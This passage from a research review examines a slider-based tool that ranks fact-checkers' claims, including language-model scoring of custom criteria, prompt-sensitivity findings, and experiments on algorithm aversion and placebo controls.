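| Gain new perspectives on checkworthiness | 3.12 | 3.81 | 0.05 |
| Search for a specific topic | 3.44 | 4.56 | 0.01 |
| Look up many relevant claims | 3.44 | 4.25 | 0.01 |
| Select the best claims efficiently | 3.56 | 4.12 | 0.08 |
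| Uncover unexpected claims | 3.75 | 4.06 | 0.21 |
| Investigate several aspects of checkworthiness | 3.38 | 4.62 | 0.01 |
| Apply several criteria | 3.31 | 4.75 | Below 0.01 |
| Apply personal criteria that others might miss | 3.69 | 4.12 | 0.19 |

The four-criteria version scored higher on every statement, and Liu and colleagues report five of the differences as significant. Their text gives the averages for applying several criteria as 3.69 and 4.12, but those figures belong to the statement about personal criteria. The correct averages are 3.31 and 4.75. This is the largest difference in the table and also the least surprising, because the statement nearly describes what the four sliders are for.

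Ratings of the two versions differed less on the statements most directly about the quality of the claims participants picked. With the four-criteria version, participants were not significantly more satisfied with their claims, and they did not rate it significantly higher for selecting the best ones. It may still have a modest benefit that a study of 16 people was too small to confirm.

The rating for finding a specific topic is harder to explain. The average rose from 3.44 to 4.56, even though both versions had the same search box and similarity slider. The "interest to the public" slider could hardly help anyone find tweets about, say, vaccines and heart disease. Perhaps the second set of tweets had clearer topics. Or participants may have liked the richer tool overall, and this may have raised their other ratings. They could easily tell which version the researchers had put more work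 into, and after spending an hour and a half on the study, they may have wanted to encourage the researchers.

In a final questionnaire, average scores ranged from 4.00 to 4.40 for usefulness and from 4.06 to 4.38 for ease of use. These scores are favourable, but the questionnaire covered only the four-criteria version, so there are no scores for the other version to compare them with.

### The claim about transparency, trust and control

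Liu and colleagues write that some participants felt the additional control made the tool more transparent and increased their trust in AI. This is the study's most relevant claim for anyone deciding whether to build sliders, and it is based on a few interview remarks.

P5 and P6, both Americans with at least 16 years' experience, said the tool they used every day was like a black box because they did not know what lay behind the claims it presented. The four-criteria version showed them what checkworthiness consisted of. Their remarks fit the complaints about Meta's queue and come from people who knew such tools well. But P5 and P6 were comparing the prototype with their work software, which differed in its data, purpose and owner as well as its sliders. The one-score version might also have seemed open compared with that software, since it had one clearly labelled slider and let them add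 their own criteria.

P4, from Australia, valued being able to use local knowledge that "doesn't necessarily apply everywhere else" and was pleased that fact-checkers could "add in our own things". She seems to be praising custom criteria, which both versions offered, so her comments don't favour four sliders over one. P7 enjoyed moving a slider instead of rewriting a search and called it "quite fun". Enjoying the tool might lead people to explore more of a list, but it is different from trusting the tool.

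The questionnaire did not directly measure trust, transparency or control. The closest item was a statement about how easy it would be to get the tool to do what the participant wanted. Participants answered it only for the four-criteria version, with an average score of 4.06 out of 5. The researchers therefore cannot say how many of the 16 trusted one version more than the other.

The study also did not test whether any increase in trust was justified. It did not record how often participants accepted a mistaken score or noticed one.

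Liu and colleagues argue that control makes up for such errors, because users who disagree with a result can change the weights or specify a new criterion. That works only if the user has noticed a problem that weights can fix. Some participants liked having the option, but the interviews don't show that anyone used it to rescue an important claim.

### What the researchers meant the prototype to do

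Liu and colleagues used research through design, an approach in which researchers build something unfinished and learn from how people use it. They describe the prototype as a probe for exploring "semi-articulated hypotheses", and planned the study to bring out fact-checkers' needs rather than to prove that the tool worked. They acknowledge that 16 participants were too few for rigorous statistics, but they preferred a small group of busy professionals to a larger group of journalism students.

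This is a good defence of the study's method, because one clear case from a probe is enough to show designers that a kind of user exists. A probe can reveal that P10 uses sliders as switches, that P8 wants to see claims nobody can verify, or that P3's priorities change with the news. When asked how they would choose between claims that met all four criteria, P2 and P7 mentioned urgency, and P4 mentioned how harmful a claim might be if people believed it. Future developers could try adding these criteria.

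The defence is weaker for statements about results. In their conclusion, the researchers list the value of sorting claims by several criteria as one of their three main findings, which is a stronger claim than a hypothesis. The evidence for it is mainly the uncorrected result on final picks, the questionnaires and the interviews.

The researchers acknowledge several other limits. The tweets were old, and P6 pointed out that judging the news value of current events differs from judging that of past ones. P3 and P13 wanted a larger collection for a more realistic test. Participants also wanted claims from their own regions, but the tweets contained few. Some participants' organisations mainly checked political claims, so sorting pandemic tweets may have differed from their usual work. The researchers would have preferred to let participants search the web for current claims, but those claims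 would have had no labels for testing the classifiers, which might also have performed worse on new topics.

### Later studies

By October 2026, no larger test of the sliders with professional fact-checkers seems to have followed. The closest recent work deals with neighbouring questions.

*Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026) describes how 22 people checked claims in articles based on data, using software that highlighted some claims and let them mark others. Of the 161 claims highlighted, the software detected 88 and the participants added 73. Two people investigated only claims that the software had found. The others were more willing to go beyond its suggestions, which was easy because they had the whole article in front of them. The software did not rank claims, so the results do not show whether people would look as far beyond the top of a list.

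Cunliffe-Jones's harm model is closer to the choice that fact-checkers face, but its trials did not involve an adjustable ranking. A study for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that researches AI risks, is using the model in 2026 to examine the effects of AI-generated misinformation. Cunliffe-Jones has called for comparing the model's predictions with real outcomes. That comparison could give a future test of sliders an outside standard, which the 16 fact-checkers' own choices could not provide.

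## Adding a ranking criterion in plain language

Users of the prototype by Liu and colleagues can add a custom criterion to rank claims by something its classifiers were not trained to score. The criterion adds new scores to the ranking, so unlike a change of weights, it can raise a claim that the classifiers scored wrongly.

### From a description to a score

Suppose the fact-checker worried about her city's water adds a criterion of her own:

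1. She names it "Baby safety" and describes it as "Claims that give parents advice which could injure a baby."
2. The software puts the name, the description and the text of one claim into a prompt for a language model. The prompt tells the model to identify whether the claim follows the description and to "output yes or no".
3. The model returns its answer with the log probabilities of the likeliest words. A log probability is the natural logarithm of a probability, so −0.22 for "yes" means e^(−0.22), or about 0.80.
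4. The probability of "yes" becomes the claim's score, and the software repeats the process for every other claim.
5. A new slider sets the weight of the criterion, and the weighted score joins the others in the total.

In the earlier example, no setting of the verifiability and harm sliders could rank the boiled-water message (claim D, with scores of 0.70 and 0.20) above the football complaint (claim E, with 0.70 for both). Suppose the new criterion gives D 0.80 and E 0.02. With all three weights at 1, D now ranks above E, with a total of 1.70 against 1.42. Unlike dragging D to the top, the criterion would also raise another false remedy that appeared the next day.

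This works only if she thinks of babies before seeing the message. The model also needs the information that boiling leaves lead in the water, because the message describes the water as safe.

Each new criterion requires running the model on the whole collection again, which caused a noticeable delay in the study with about 500 tweets. A newsroom that handles hundreds of thousands of sentences a day would probably apply a new criterion only to claims that had passed a faster filter. The criterion could not then recover any claims the filter had discarded.

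### Getting a graded score from a model

A "yes" or "no" from the model would split claims into two groups but not rank them within each group. Liu and colleagues therefore needed token probabilities, the model's probabilities for each possible next word or part of a word. They used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 because it was the only GPT model that supplied the probabilities they needed when they built the prototype.

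Majer and Šnajder (2024), in *Claim Check-Worthiness Detection*, later obtained such probabilities from GPT-4 as well. They turned the human annotators' guidelines into prompts and ranked claims by the probability of a positive answer. In one test set, 39 of 251 COVID-19 tweets were check-worthy, so ten tweets picked at random would include one or two. GPT-4's top ten included nine check-worthy tweets, compared with six for GPT-3.5 and two for the small Llama 3 8B. Majer and Šnajder had picked a prompt that performed well for each model, and a newsroom would need its own labelled claims to do the same.

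Custom scores also need to be well calibrated, so that about 80 per cent of the claims scored 0.80 meet the criterion. Poor calibration can change how much a criterion counts in a weighted sum. If a language model gives nearly every claim either 0.98 or 0.02, while the harm classifier's scores mostly lie between 0.30 and 0.70, the custom criterion will dominate the ranking even when both weights are equal. In Majer and Šnajder's tests, the most accurate prompts were usually also the best calibrated.

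Developers can also get graded scores from a model that returns only text. They can ask for a number, as Amatya and colleagues did, though many claims may then tie on round figures. They can also ask the same question in ten wordings, or ask several models, and use the share of "yes" answers as the score. Repeated questions take more computation than a single one, and a middling score means the answers disagreed about whether the claim fits the criterion, not that it fits moderately well.

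### What the sixteen fact-checkers wrote

With the four-criteria version, the 16 participants created 19 custom criteria.

| Subject | Names of the criteria | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccines | VAERS; myocarditis; Covid vaccine death; vaccine deny; vaccine cause harm | 5 |
| Numbers | Statistics (two people); statistical claims; data related claim | 4 |
| People | Politicians; exclude politicians; famous people | 3 |
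| Spread | Viral; virality; likelihood to spread | 3 |
| Other | Conspiracy theories; chaos; harmful; prominence | 4 |

Because the instructions told everyone to create a criterion, the list doesn't show how often people would want one at work. Some criteria overlapped with sliders they already had. P15 wrote one called "harmful", and a user who raises both that slider and the built-in harm slider counts harm twice. Criteria about numbers can also overlap with verifiability, because claims with numbers are often the easiest to verify.

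Liu and colleagues distinguish between targeted and abstract descriptions. P13 wrote a targeted one for claims that mention VAERS, the American register of health problems reported after vaccination, or deaths and reactions linked to COVID-19 vaccines. She had often reported on the subject and knew the wording of such claims. Participants liked putting several related phrases into one description instead of searching for each. P15 wanted to find what opponents of vaccination claimed about deaths, without the many other claims about COVID-19 deaths that a keyword search would return.

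Abstract descriptions name a quality that claims on any topic might have. P3 used "likelihood to spread" to find extreme claims likely to create fear and panic, and P1 used "chaos" to find content meant to cause chaos among the population. P12 and P15 thought abstract descriptions would help people who had little experience with a topic or didn't yet know what they were looking for.

Based on such remarks, Liu and colleagues suggest that fact-checkers would use abstract criteria when a story breaks and targeted ones once they know its recurring falsehoods. This is plausible, but the participants sorted old tweets about a familiar subject, so the study did not follow anyone through a developing story. Some descriptions also mixed the two types. P9's "vaccine cause harm" resembled the built-in harm criterion but specified the kind of story P9 had in mind, such as claims that a particular group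 intends to hurt people.

### Results with and without custom criteria

The table gives averages per participant for the rounds before and after they wrote a custom criterion.

| Measure | One score: before | One score: after | p-value | Four criteria: before | Four criteria: after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches | 2.00 | 1.06 | 0.16 | 2.56 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Movements of the checkworthiness sliders | 1.38 | 1.31 | 0.67 | 6.44 | 3.69 | 0.12 |
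| Movements of the query-similarity slider | 1.12 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 1.44 | 0.38 | 0.04 |
| Claims collected | 5.25 | 4.06 | 0.43 | 5.44 | 4.75 | 0.78 |
| Final picks found in that round | 1.44 | 1.88 | 0.26 | 2.06 | 1.75 | 0.20 |

The clearest change with the four-criteria version is the fall in searches, from 2.56 to 0.50. A custom criterion can partly replace a search query, and P14 said it meant one less thing to type into the search bar. But the custom round always came after the other one. By then participants had already searched the collection and may have been tired, so searches could have fallen even if the language model had no effect.

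The order also affects the final picks. Participants chose their best claims from everything they had collected, so strong claims from the first round left less room for claims from the second. With the one-score version, the custom round supplied 44 per cent of the claims collected and 57 per cent of the final picks. With the four-criteria version, the figures were 47 and 46 per cent. Custom criteria may help more when users have no other way to say what kind of claim they want, but neither change in final picks was statistically significant.

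Liu and colleagues go further in their discussion and say that custom criteria might reduce performance when combined with the four built-in ones. They blame the wording of the descriptions or the limits of GPT-3.5. The figures could equally mean that participants had found most of the good claims before the custom round began. If half of the participants had started with the custom round, the researchers could have told these explanations apart.

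### Trouble with wording and with unexplained matches

P4, P9 and P10 found it hard to write a good description. P4 said, "I don't know how to correctly word my idea in the prompt". Other participants could not tell why the tool had returned a claim. P2 could not trace the results back to the separate things she had written. P7 wanted the tool to highlight the matching words in each claim, such as references to the spike protein if the description mentioned it. P1 wanted to know when the model had gone beyond the words in his description and inferred something related.

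The two complaints are connected, because users who can't see why a claim matched have little information to guide them when they rewrite the description. Adding detail doesn't reliably help. In Majer and Šnajder's tests with GPT-4, replacing a short task definition with full guidelines and examples raised F1 from 0.885 to 0.927 on presidential debates but lowered it from 0.773 to 0.596 on environmental claims.

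In *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024) studied the same difficulty with 37 non-programmers. Each participant labelled 100 YouTube comments as ones to keep or remove, then had 15 minutes with each of three methods to build a filter that matched those labels: describing unwanted comments to a language model, writing keyword rules, or labelling more examples. Descriptions caught the most unwanted comments, with recall 0.23 higher than rules and 0.21 higher than labelled examples. But on average, the F1 of the description-based filters reached 95 per cent of its peak within five minutes and then improved little.

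Participants tended to add new kinds of unwanted comment rather than refine their existing descriptions, which took more thought. Those who could recognise an unwanted comment but not define one found labelling examples easiest. Fact-checkers who judge harm case by case may be in the same position.

### Whether a criterion measures what its author meant

A custom criterion can fail because the model misapplies the description, or because the description depends on information that the text of a claim cannot show. The table covers some of the participants' criteria.

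| Criterion | What the text can show | What the text cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics | Numbers and percentages | Nothing that the description needs |
| VAERS | A mention of the register or of reactions to vaccines | Nothing that the description needs |
| Vaccine denying | A rejection of vaccines, perhaps with a report or personal story | Whether the report is bogus or the story exaggerated |
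| Chaos | Alarming content | What the writer was trying to achieve |
| Viral | Dramatic or catchy wording | How many people have seen or shared the claim |

"Viral" is the clearest mismatch between what a fact-checker meant by a criterion and what the model could score. In the interview, P10 treated a claim as viral if it had reached the team's WhatsApp helpline or turned up in many posts on Facebook or Twitter. If the "viral" criterion meant the same, GPT-3.5 could not apply it, because the prompt contained only the claim's text. It could score only whether the claim sounded like something people share. The prototype already showed repost, quote and like counts when a user hovered over a tweet, so a slider based on those counts would have measured spread without a language model.

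P3's "likelihood to spread" is easier to defend because its description explicitly treats frightening language as a sign that a claim might spread. If frightening claims don't spread further, the model could follow the description perfectly and still rank claims badly. The criterion could also repeat an error in the harm score. The word "murdered" could give the football complaint a high score for both spread and harm, while the calmly worded message about boiling water would score low on both.

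### How well language models apply written criteria

Recent language models follow written rules well. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026), 13 models and the three researchers answered the same yes-or-no questions about 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. All but one older, weaker model agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with one another. The models disagreed mostly about texts on which the researchers also disagreed, and clearer rules increased agreement among people and between people and models.

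These results make it less likely that a newer model would misapply a clear description, but the rules in the study were far more detailed than the participants' one or two sentences. The rules defined the topic and each category, described the data and explained how to classify a text. GPT-5.5 helped write them and was one of the models tested, which may have favoured it, although the main findings held in a further test with the original rules from three papers. More importantly for custom criteria, two readers can agree on how to apply a rule even if it doesn't match what its author meant. Wang and colleagues came closer to testing for this by comparing each filter with its author's own labels.

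#### Small changes in wording

The description's wording can affect the results even when its meaning stays the same. In *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, Liu (2026, not the Liu who built the prototype) wrote 20 versions of an instruction to sort questions by the type of answer they call for. GPT-4o mini's accuracy ranged from 55 to 81 per cent across the versions. Taking the majority answer from ten versions raised average accuracy by about 9 per cent and removed most of the variation. Results varied much less when the task was to rate how true a statement was. Both models in the study were small and fairly old, so the effect may differ in size for current ones.

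*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) reports that rearranging the clauses of a prompt shifted results by 8 to 28 percentage points, while replacing words with synonyms made no significant difference. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) finds that prompts with the same meaning can produce quite different log probabilities. Rewording a criterion could therefore change the ranking even if every "yes" or "no" answer stayed the same.

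That analysis also found that the fixed template around a question influenced the model's raw scores more than the question itself did. Users of the prototype wrote the description but not the template, so they controlled only part of what determined their scores.

### Checks a user could make

Nakamura and colleagues advise researchers to apply their rules by hand to a small random sample before using a model. A fact-checker could do this with ten claims in a few minutes, writing "yes" or "no" beside each one before seeing the model's scores, so that they don't sway her. If only one claim in ten meets the criterion, a random sample of ten has a 35 per cent chance of containing none that do, so she should include three or four that she expects to meet it and a few that only just miss.

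Ten claims are enough to reveal a serious misunderstanding but too few to measure accuracy. A model that is right 70 per cent of the time would still match the fact-checker on at least nine of the ten in 15 per cent of such tests. Labelling 100 claims, as in Wang and colleagues' study, would be worth the effort for a criterion that a newsroom plans to use for months, but probably not for a single morning's search.

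Other checks look for particular faults:

- **Tone:** She can rewrite one claim in calm and in alarming language. If its "viral" score changes a great deal, the criterion is responding to tone.
- **Direction:** The sliders can only promote claims, so P4 had to phrase "exclude politicians" as something for claims to satisfy. Scoring one claim about a politician and one about something else would show whether the model had understood it the wrong way round.
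- **Wording:** She can describe the criterion in two or three ways and compare the top 20 claims. If the lists differ widely, she can average the scores.
- **Borderline cases:** If the tool can query several models, she can read the claims on which they disagree, since these are likely to show where the description is unclear.

When a test fails, the fact-checker can add the misjudged claims to the description as examples, as some of Wang and colleagues' participants did. She then needs ten new claims for the next test, because she revised the description to fit the old ones.

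## Experiments on whether control reassures people even when it changes little

The study of sixteen fact-checkers could not show whether sliders led to better choices or only made the tool more pleasant to use. Experiments in other fields have separated these effects by limiting how much people could change, or by giving them controls that did not work. Most participants were students or members of the public who made forecasts or read social media feeds.

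### Forecasts that people can adjust

Many people avoid a forecasting program once they know it makes mistakes, even if it is more accurate than they are. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) tested whether people would accept an imperfect program if they could change its forecasts.

Participants predicted high-school students' percentile ranks on a national maths test from nine facts about each student. They could earn a bonus for accuracy. A statistical model was available to help, and the researchers told everyone that it was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Before starting, most participants had to choose between the model's forecasts and their own. Those who rejected the model never saw its forecasts. The first study had 288 participants in a university laboratory, and the second had 816 online.

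| Study | Changes allowed to the model's forecasts | Chose the model | Average change by those who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | None | 32% | None |
| First | Up to 10 percentiles on each forecast | 76% | 4.71 |
| First | Any change, but to only 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% | 5.29 |
| Second | None | 47% | None |
| Second | Up to 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.00 |
| Second | Up to 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.61 |
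| Second | Up to 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.33 |

Participants were much more willing to use the model when they could change its output, but the size of the permitted change made little difference. A limit of 2 percentiles attracted about as many people as a limit of 10, though 2 is very small compared with the model's error of 17.5 percentiles. Participants also changed the output by less than they were allowed to.

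In both studies, the groups that could make changes were more accurate than the group that could not because more of them used the model, not because their changes improved it. A third study assigned each of 818 online participants a method for the first ten forecasts. People who had to accept the model's forecasts unchanged were significantly more accurate than those who could change them freely, but less satisfied. People who could change each forecast by up to 10 percentiles were about as satisfied as those with complete freedom.

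#### When the gain outweighs the damage

Allowing adjustments therefore has two effects on accuracy. It persuades more people to use the model, and it lets them make the model's forecasts worse. If *u*₀ is the share of people who use the model when they cannot adjust it, and *u*₁ is the share when they can, then

reduction in average error = (*u*₁ − *u*₀) × (own error − model's error) − *u*₁ × (adjusted error − model's error).

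In the last ten forecasts of the third study, when participants could choose their method, people who relied on themselves had an average error of 24.50 percentiles, compared with 18.20 for those who used the model unchanged. If adjustability raises use of the model from 47 to 71 per cent, as in the second study, the extra users would reduce the average error by 0.24 × 6.30, or about 1.5 percentiles. People who could adjust by up to 10 percentiles had an average error of 17.90, so their changes did not increase the average error. Those who could adjust freely had an average error of 20.25, which would cancel nearly all of the gain. This calculation combines two studies and ignores differences between the people who chose each method.

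If everyone already uses the tool, *u*₀ and *u*₁ are both 1, so the first part of the formula is zero and the result depends only on whether people's changes improve the ranking. Many fact-checkers are close to this point, since most of those in the slider study already found the majority of their claims with monitoring tools.

#### Later trust in the model

After the first ten forecasts, Dietvorst and colleagues told participants how large their errors had been and let them choose a method for the next ten. Of those who had been able to change the model's forecasts, 30 per cent now chose to use them unchanged, compared with 12 per cent of those who had not. Having some control seems to have made people more willing to give it up. But the second group had only watched the model's forecasts, so they had not found out how inaccurate their own would be. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that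 this may explain part of the difference.

Adjustable advice appeals to people whether it comes from an algorithm or another person. In a supplementary experiment, being able to change forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised the share of participants who used the model's forecasts from 46 to 69 per cent, and the share who used another person's from 21 to 41 per cent.

### Replications and failures to replicate

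Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, repeated the experiment with a different task and registered their plan in advance. Their 280 participants used the weather, the time and the type of day to predict how many bicycles people would hire in a given hour. They could choose to use a model whose predictions were off by about 80 bicycles on average. When participants could change its predictions by up to 50 bicycles, 73.9 per cent chose to use it, compared with 51.1 per cent when they could not.

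Half the participants also saw charts of how each factor, such as temperature, affected the model's predictions. This let the researchers separate the effect of seeing how a model works from the effect of being able to change its output. The table gives the average error, measured in bicycles.

| Changes allowed | Charts shown | No charts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 121.6 | 137.0 |
| Up to 50 bicycles | 105.8 | 113.4 |
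| Any | 96.6 | 102.7 |

Being able to make changes had a clear effect on the error, but the charts did not. Participants who saw the charts were also only slightly more likely to choose the model (63.9 per cent, against 60.2 per cent of those who did not). Errors were slightly lower with charts in every row, but Bohlen and colleagues estimate that they would have needed 1,289 participants to detect so small an effect reliably. The charts also appeared only once, before the predictions began, and described the model's general logic. Showing a fact-checker the harm score for each claim would give her more specific information when she needs it.

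Even the participants with complete freedom had an average error of about 100 bicycles, worse than the model's stated 80. Sixty-eight people beat the model, and 67 of them had access to its predictions, which may mean that they spotted some of its mistakes. But each person made only 20 predictions, so some of them were probably lucky.

Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, found a smaller effect on people's choices. They gave the test-score task to 292 people in Switzerland, mostly students, and offered them forecasts from either the statistical model or another person, telling them that the two were equally accurate. When participants had to accept the forecasts unchanged, they chose the model 66 per cent of the time. Letting them make changes raised this by 7 percentage points and raised their confidence in the submitted forecasts from 41 to 48 out of 100, although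 their changes made the forecasts less accurate.

#### Control over how the model works

Outcome control means changing a finished forecast, while process control means influencing how the model produces its forecasts. Sliders mainly give process control, because they change how the software calculates the whole ranking. Dragging one claim up the list changes only the outcome.

Cheng and Chouldechova (2023) compared outcome control with process control among participants from two online platforms. Their results only partly confirmed the earlier findings on outcome control. For process control, letting people choose the training algorithm reduced aversion, but letting them change the model's inputs did not. Giving people both kinds of control reduced aversion no more than giving them one.

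Of the kinds of control tested in these experiments, changing the inputs is the closest to choosing which criteria a ranking uses, and it failed to reassure people. The match is loose, since a slider also shows its effect on the list immediately. Still, a developer cannot assume that fact-checkers will respond to a harm slider as the forecasters responded to changing a number.

*Algorithm Aversion Persists*, a conference poster by Kilburn and Jackson (2025), reports the clearest negative result. Being able to customise a decision aid had no significant effect on trust, while previous experience with one reduced it. The published summary gives no sample size, so the result is weak evidence against an effect. Trust also differs from use, since people may use an adjustable tool because they distrust it and want to be able to overrule it.

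### Settings that do not work

Forecasting experiments give people a small amount of real control, while a placebo setting gives them none because it appears to work but does something other than its labelled function. Vaccaro and colleagues (2018), in *The Illusion of Control*, used such settings in an interview study and an online experiment about social media feeds. One setting was a slider that was supposed to select posts by popularity, but the placebo version shuffled them at random.

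Viewers were more satisfied when they had controls, whether or not the controls worked. The placebo slider raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale compared with having no setting. With both the working and the random controls, when posts did not match what participants had asked for, they easily found explanations that fitted the setting and often blamed themselves.

#### A much smaller effect in 2025

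Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025), a team that included Vaccaro, tested the finding again in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*. They recruited a random sample of American adults and analysed data from 762 of them. Each person browsed a feed of Twitter posts for 60 seconds, then rated their satisfaction and feeling of control.

| Setting | What happened to the feed | People | Share who used the setting |
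|---|---|---|---|
| None | Newest posts first | 66 | None available |
| None | Random order | 66 | None available |
| Working slider | Showed posts at the chosen level of popularity | 254 | 32% |
| Placebo slider | Showed random groups of posts | 226 | 28% |
| "Swap" button | Exchanged the first two threads | 150 | 29% |

The researchers used the groups to test four explanations for the original result. People might expect a slider to improve the feed and then believe that it has. They might enjoy clicking, in which case the nearly useless button would also please them. They might like having a control even if they never touch it. Or a shuffled feed might be more interesting, with or without a slider.

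The effect almost disappeared. The largest estimated difference between any two groups was 0.13 of a point on a seven-point scale, between a working slider and a shuffled feed with no setting. Satisfaction rose slightly among people who used a slider, which fitted the first explanation. Using the placebo raised the estimated chance of feeling in control from 8 to 12 per cent.

Most people in this sample did not use their own Twitter accounts in the experiment, so they may have cared little about the feed. The researchers therefore also studied 123 people who viewed their own feeds. Between 60 and 67 per cent of those with a slider used it, about twice the share in the main sample, but the effect on satisfaction was again small. People in this group who left the slider alone also felt more in control than those without one, but they were no more satisfied.

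Hsu and colleagues suggest a practical reason for the stronger result in 2018. The earlier feed showed ten posts at a time, so moving even a random slider let people see more posts. In the new experiment, they could keep scrolling. Part of the apparent placebo effect in 2018 may therefore have come from seeing more posts, which was a real benefit but not the one described on the slider's label.

#### Choice alone rarely creates an illusion

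Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) examined a related belief, that choosing makes people overestimate their chances. The standard example is someone who feels luckier with a lottery ticket they picked themselves. The researchers expected to confirm the effect, but in the 17 experiments of *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, with 10,825 participants, they rarely found it unless choosing really did improve the odds. In the exceptions, some participants already believed that identical options were different, and chose accordingly.

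This agrees with the small effects in the newer feed experiment. Merely having a slider may do little to mislead a fact-checker, but a misleading label could do more, because if a slider is labeled "harmful", she has a reason to believe that the claims it promotes are harmful.

A checkworthiness tool can contain unintended placebo controls. For example, the language model scored custom criteria for viral claims from wording alone. Raising the slider for one of these criteria reorders the list, so it appears to work, but it does not select claims by how many people saw them.

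### How much control is enough

The forecasting experiments suggest that people want some control but gain little satisfaction from more. People who could adjust the forecasts freely were no more satisfied than those limited to adjustments of 10 percentiles, and their forecasts were less accurate. Cheng and Chouldechova likewise found no added benefit from combining two kinds of control.

More control can save work if people use it early. According to *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024), earlier research found that letting forecasters choose a model and its settings could increase their satisfaction and reduce how many changes they made afterwards. The forecasters did not always pick the best model, but they were often good at avoiding the worst. Fact-checkers might benefit similarly from choosing between a few sensible presets at the start of the day. A preset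 that ranks celebrity gossip above dangerous health advice is easy to reject, even for someone who could not say whether harm should count 1.3 or 1.5 times as much as reach.

More sliders can also create more work without a clear benefit. The sixteen fact-checkers moved sliders far more often with four criteria than with one overall score, but they collected almost the same number of claims. In the feed experiment, by contrast, about two-thirds of the main sample never touched the popularity slider, so they could not have benefited from its filtering.

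### Whether reassurance is a benefit

Reassurance is useful if it persuades people to use a tool that performs better than they do. As the forecasting studies illustrate, staff may abandon a model if their manager insists that they accept every forecast unchanged, but letting them adjust each forecast slightly keeps most of the model's accuracy. Dietvorst and colleagues concede that people's adjustments often make the forecasts worse, but argue that this may be worth accepting to reduce error overall.

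False reassurance sometimes does very little harm, as with the fake buttons at pedestrian crossings and in lifts that Hsu and colleagues mention. They object much more strongly to fake settings on social media, partly because many people get news there and need accurate information to judge that news.

Checkworthiness scores fit the favourable case less well. The prototype's classifier seems to have matched the final labels less often than the human annotators did, so the software is probably a worse judge of any one claim than a careful person, but it can sort far more claims than people have time to read. Reassurance helps if it makes a sceptical fact-checker willing to start with the ranked list instead of searching at random, but it does harm if she assumes that low-ranked claims are unimportant and stops looking for good ones elsewhere.

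The self-blame that Vaccaro and colleagues observed could make this worse. Suppose a fact-checker raises the harm slider and finds the football fan's complaint about a "murdered" team at the top. She would probably blame the software if the ranking were fixed, but with sliders she might conclude that she chose poor weights, spend ten minutes moving them, and never report the wrong score. Similarly, if a custom criterion gives poor results, she might blame her own wording even though the language model misapplied a clear description.

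On the other hand, a fact-checker with no control might stop using the software and miss the claims it ranks well. A newsroom could reduce both risks by telling users which mistakes the sliders cannot fix and giving them a simple way to report a wrong score.

### What carries over to fact-checkers

People have preferred adjustable advice in experiments run in a university laboratory and on several online platforms, with forecasts of both test scores and bicycle hire. Professionals may well share this preference. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a survey of 149 professional forecasters in which many either did not use algorithms or gave them too little weight, but they write that experiments with professionals would be especially informative.

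Training does not necessarily remove the aversion. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared how members of the public and people from West Point, the American military academy, used advice to identify aircraft. The public rejected correct advice 45.1 per cent of the time and the West Point group 44.4 per cent. However, military training differs from long experience of a particular judgement, and the figures do not show how either group would have responded to advice they could adjust.

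The findings on accuracy are harder to apply to fact-checkers' choice of weights. A student's test result shows whether changing a forecast made it better or worse, but no such result exists for whether harm should count for more than public interest. Two fact-checkers can disagree about this without either making an error, and each has effective control if the list comes closer to her own priorities. The forecasting results apply more directly when a fact-checker corrects a score, for example by saying that a claim is more harmful than the model estimated, because later evidence could contradict her judgement.

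For the same reason, developers should be careful about copying the narrow limits that worked for forecasts. If each slider were restricted to a small range around a default, users might feel almost as much in control as with the full range, but the developers' priorities would decide most of the ranking. Dietvorst and colleagues warn that large changes may improve accuracy when people have important information that the algorithm lacks, as a fact-checker does when she has just read about lead in her city's pipes.

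The studies also differ in feedback. In the third forecasting study, participants learned how large their errors had been before they chose a method again. Sele and Chugunova gave no feedback, because users of real systems often cannot find out straight away whether a prediction was right. Fact-checkers usually learn even less about the claims they never saw. If sliders make them too confident in a ranking, they may use it for months before a missed claim gives them a reason to doubt it.

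## Experiments on whether people correct wrong automated scores

Users can correct a wrong score only if they notice it and the tool lets them change it. The experiment closest to the checkworthiness sliders is in *Believe it or not* (2018), in which Nguyen, Kharosekar and colleagues let members of the public adjust the inputs of a system that judged whether claims were true. One of the researchers, Matthew Lease, later helped build the slider prototype.

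### Sliders that change a verdict

The system reached its verdict in three steps:

1. It searched for articles about the claim.
2. A classifier estimated each headline's stance, meaning whether it supported the claim, denied it or did neither.
3. A second classifier combined the stances into a probability that the claim was true. It gave more weight to sources that had supported true claims and denied false ones in the training data.

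Each article had one slider for its stance and another for its source's reputation, and the verdict changed as soon as the user moved either. The reputation slider works much like a weight. The stance slider lets the user correct a score, which the checkworthiness prototype does not allow.

Nguyen and colleagues recruited workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and asked them to judge five claims. Both classifiers were about 70 per cent accurate on average, but the errors were concentrated in a few claims. The stance classifier misclassified 80 per cent of the articles about the first claim, 90 per cent for the second, 30 per cent for the third and none for the last two. The first claim was that the golfer Tiger Woods was serving a suspension for failing a drug test. Many articles denied it, but the classifier had learned from articles about an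 unrelated claim to treat his name as a sign of support.

#### Results without sliders

In the first experiment, 113 people judged the claims without sliders. One group saw only the headlines and their sources, and the other also saw the predicted stances and reputations. Participants answered on a five-step scale from "definitely false" to "definitely true", and the researchers counted how many steps each answer was from the correct one.

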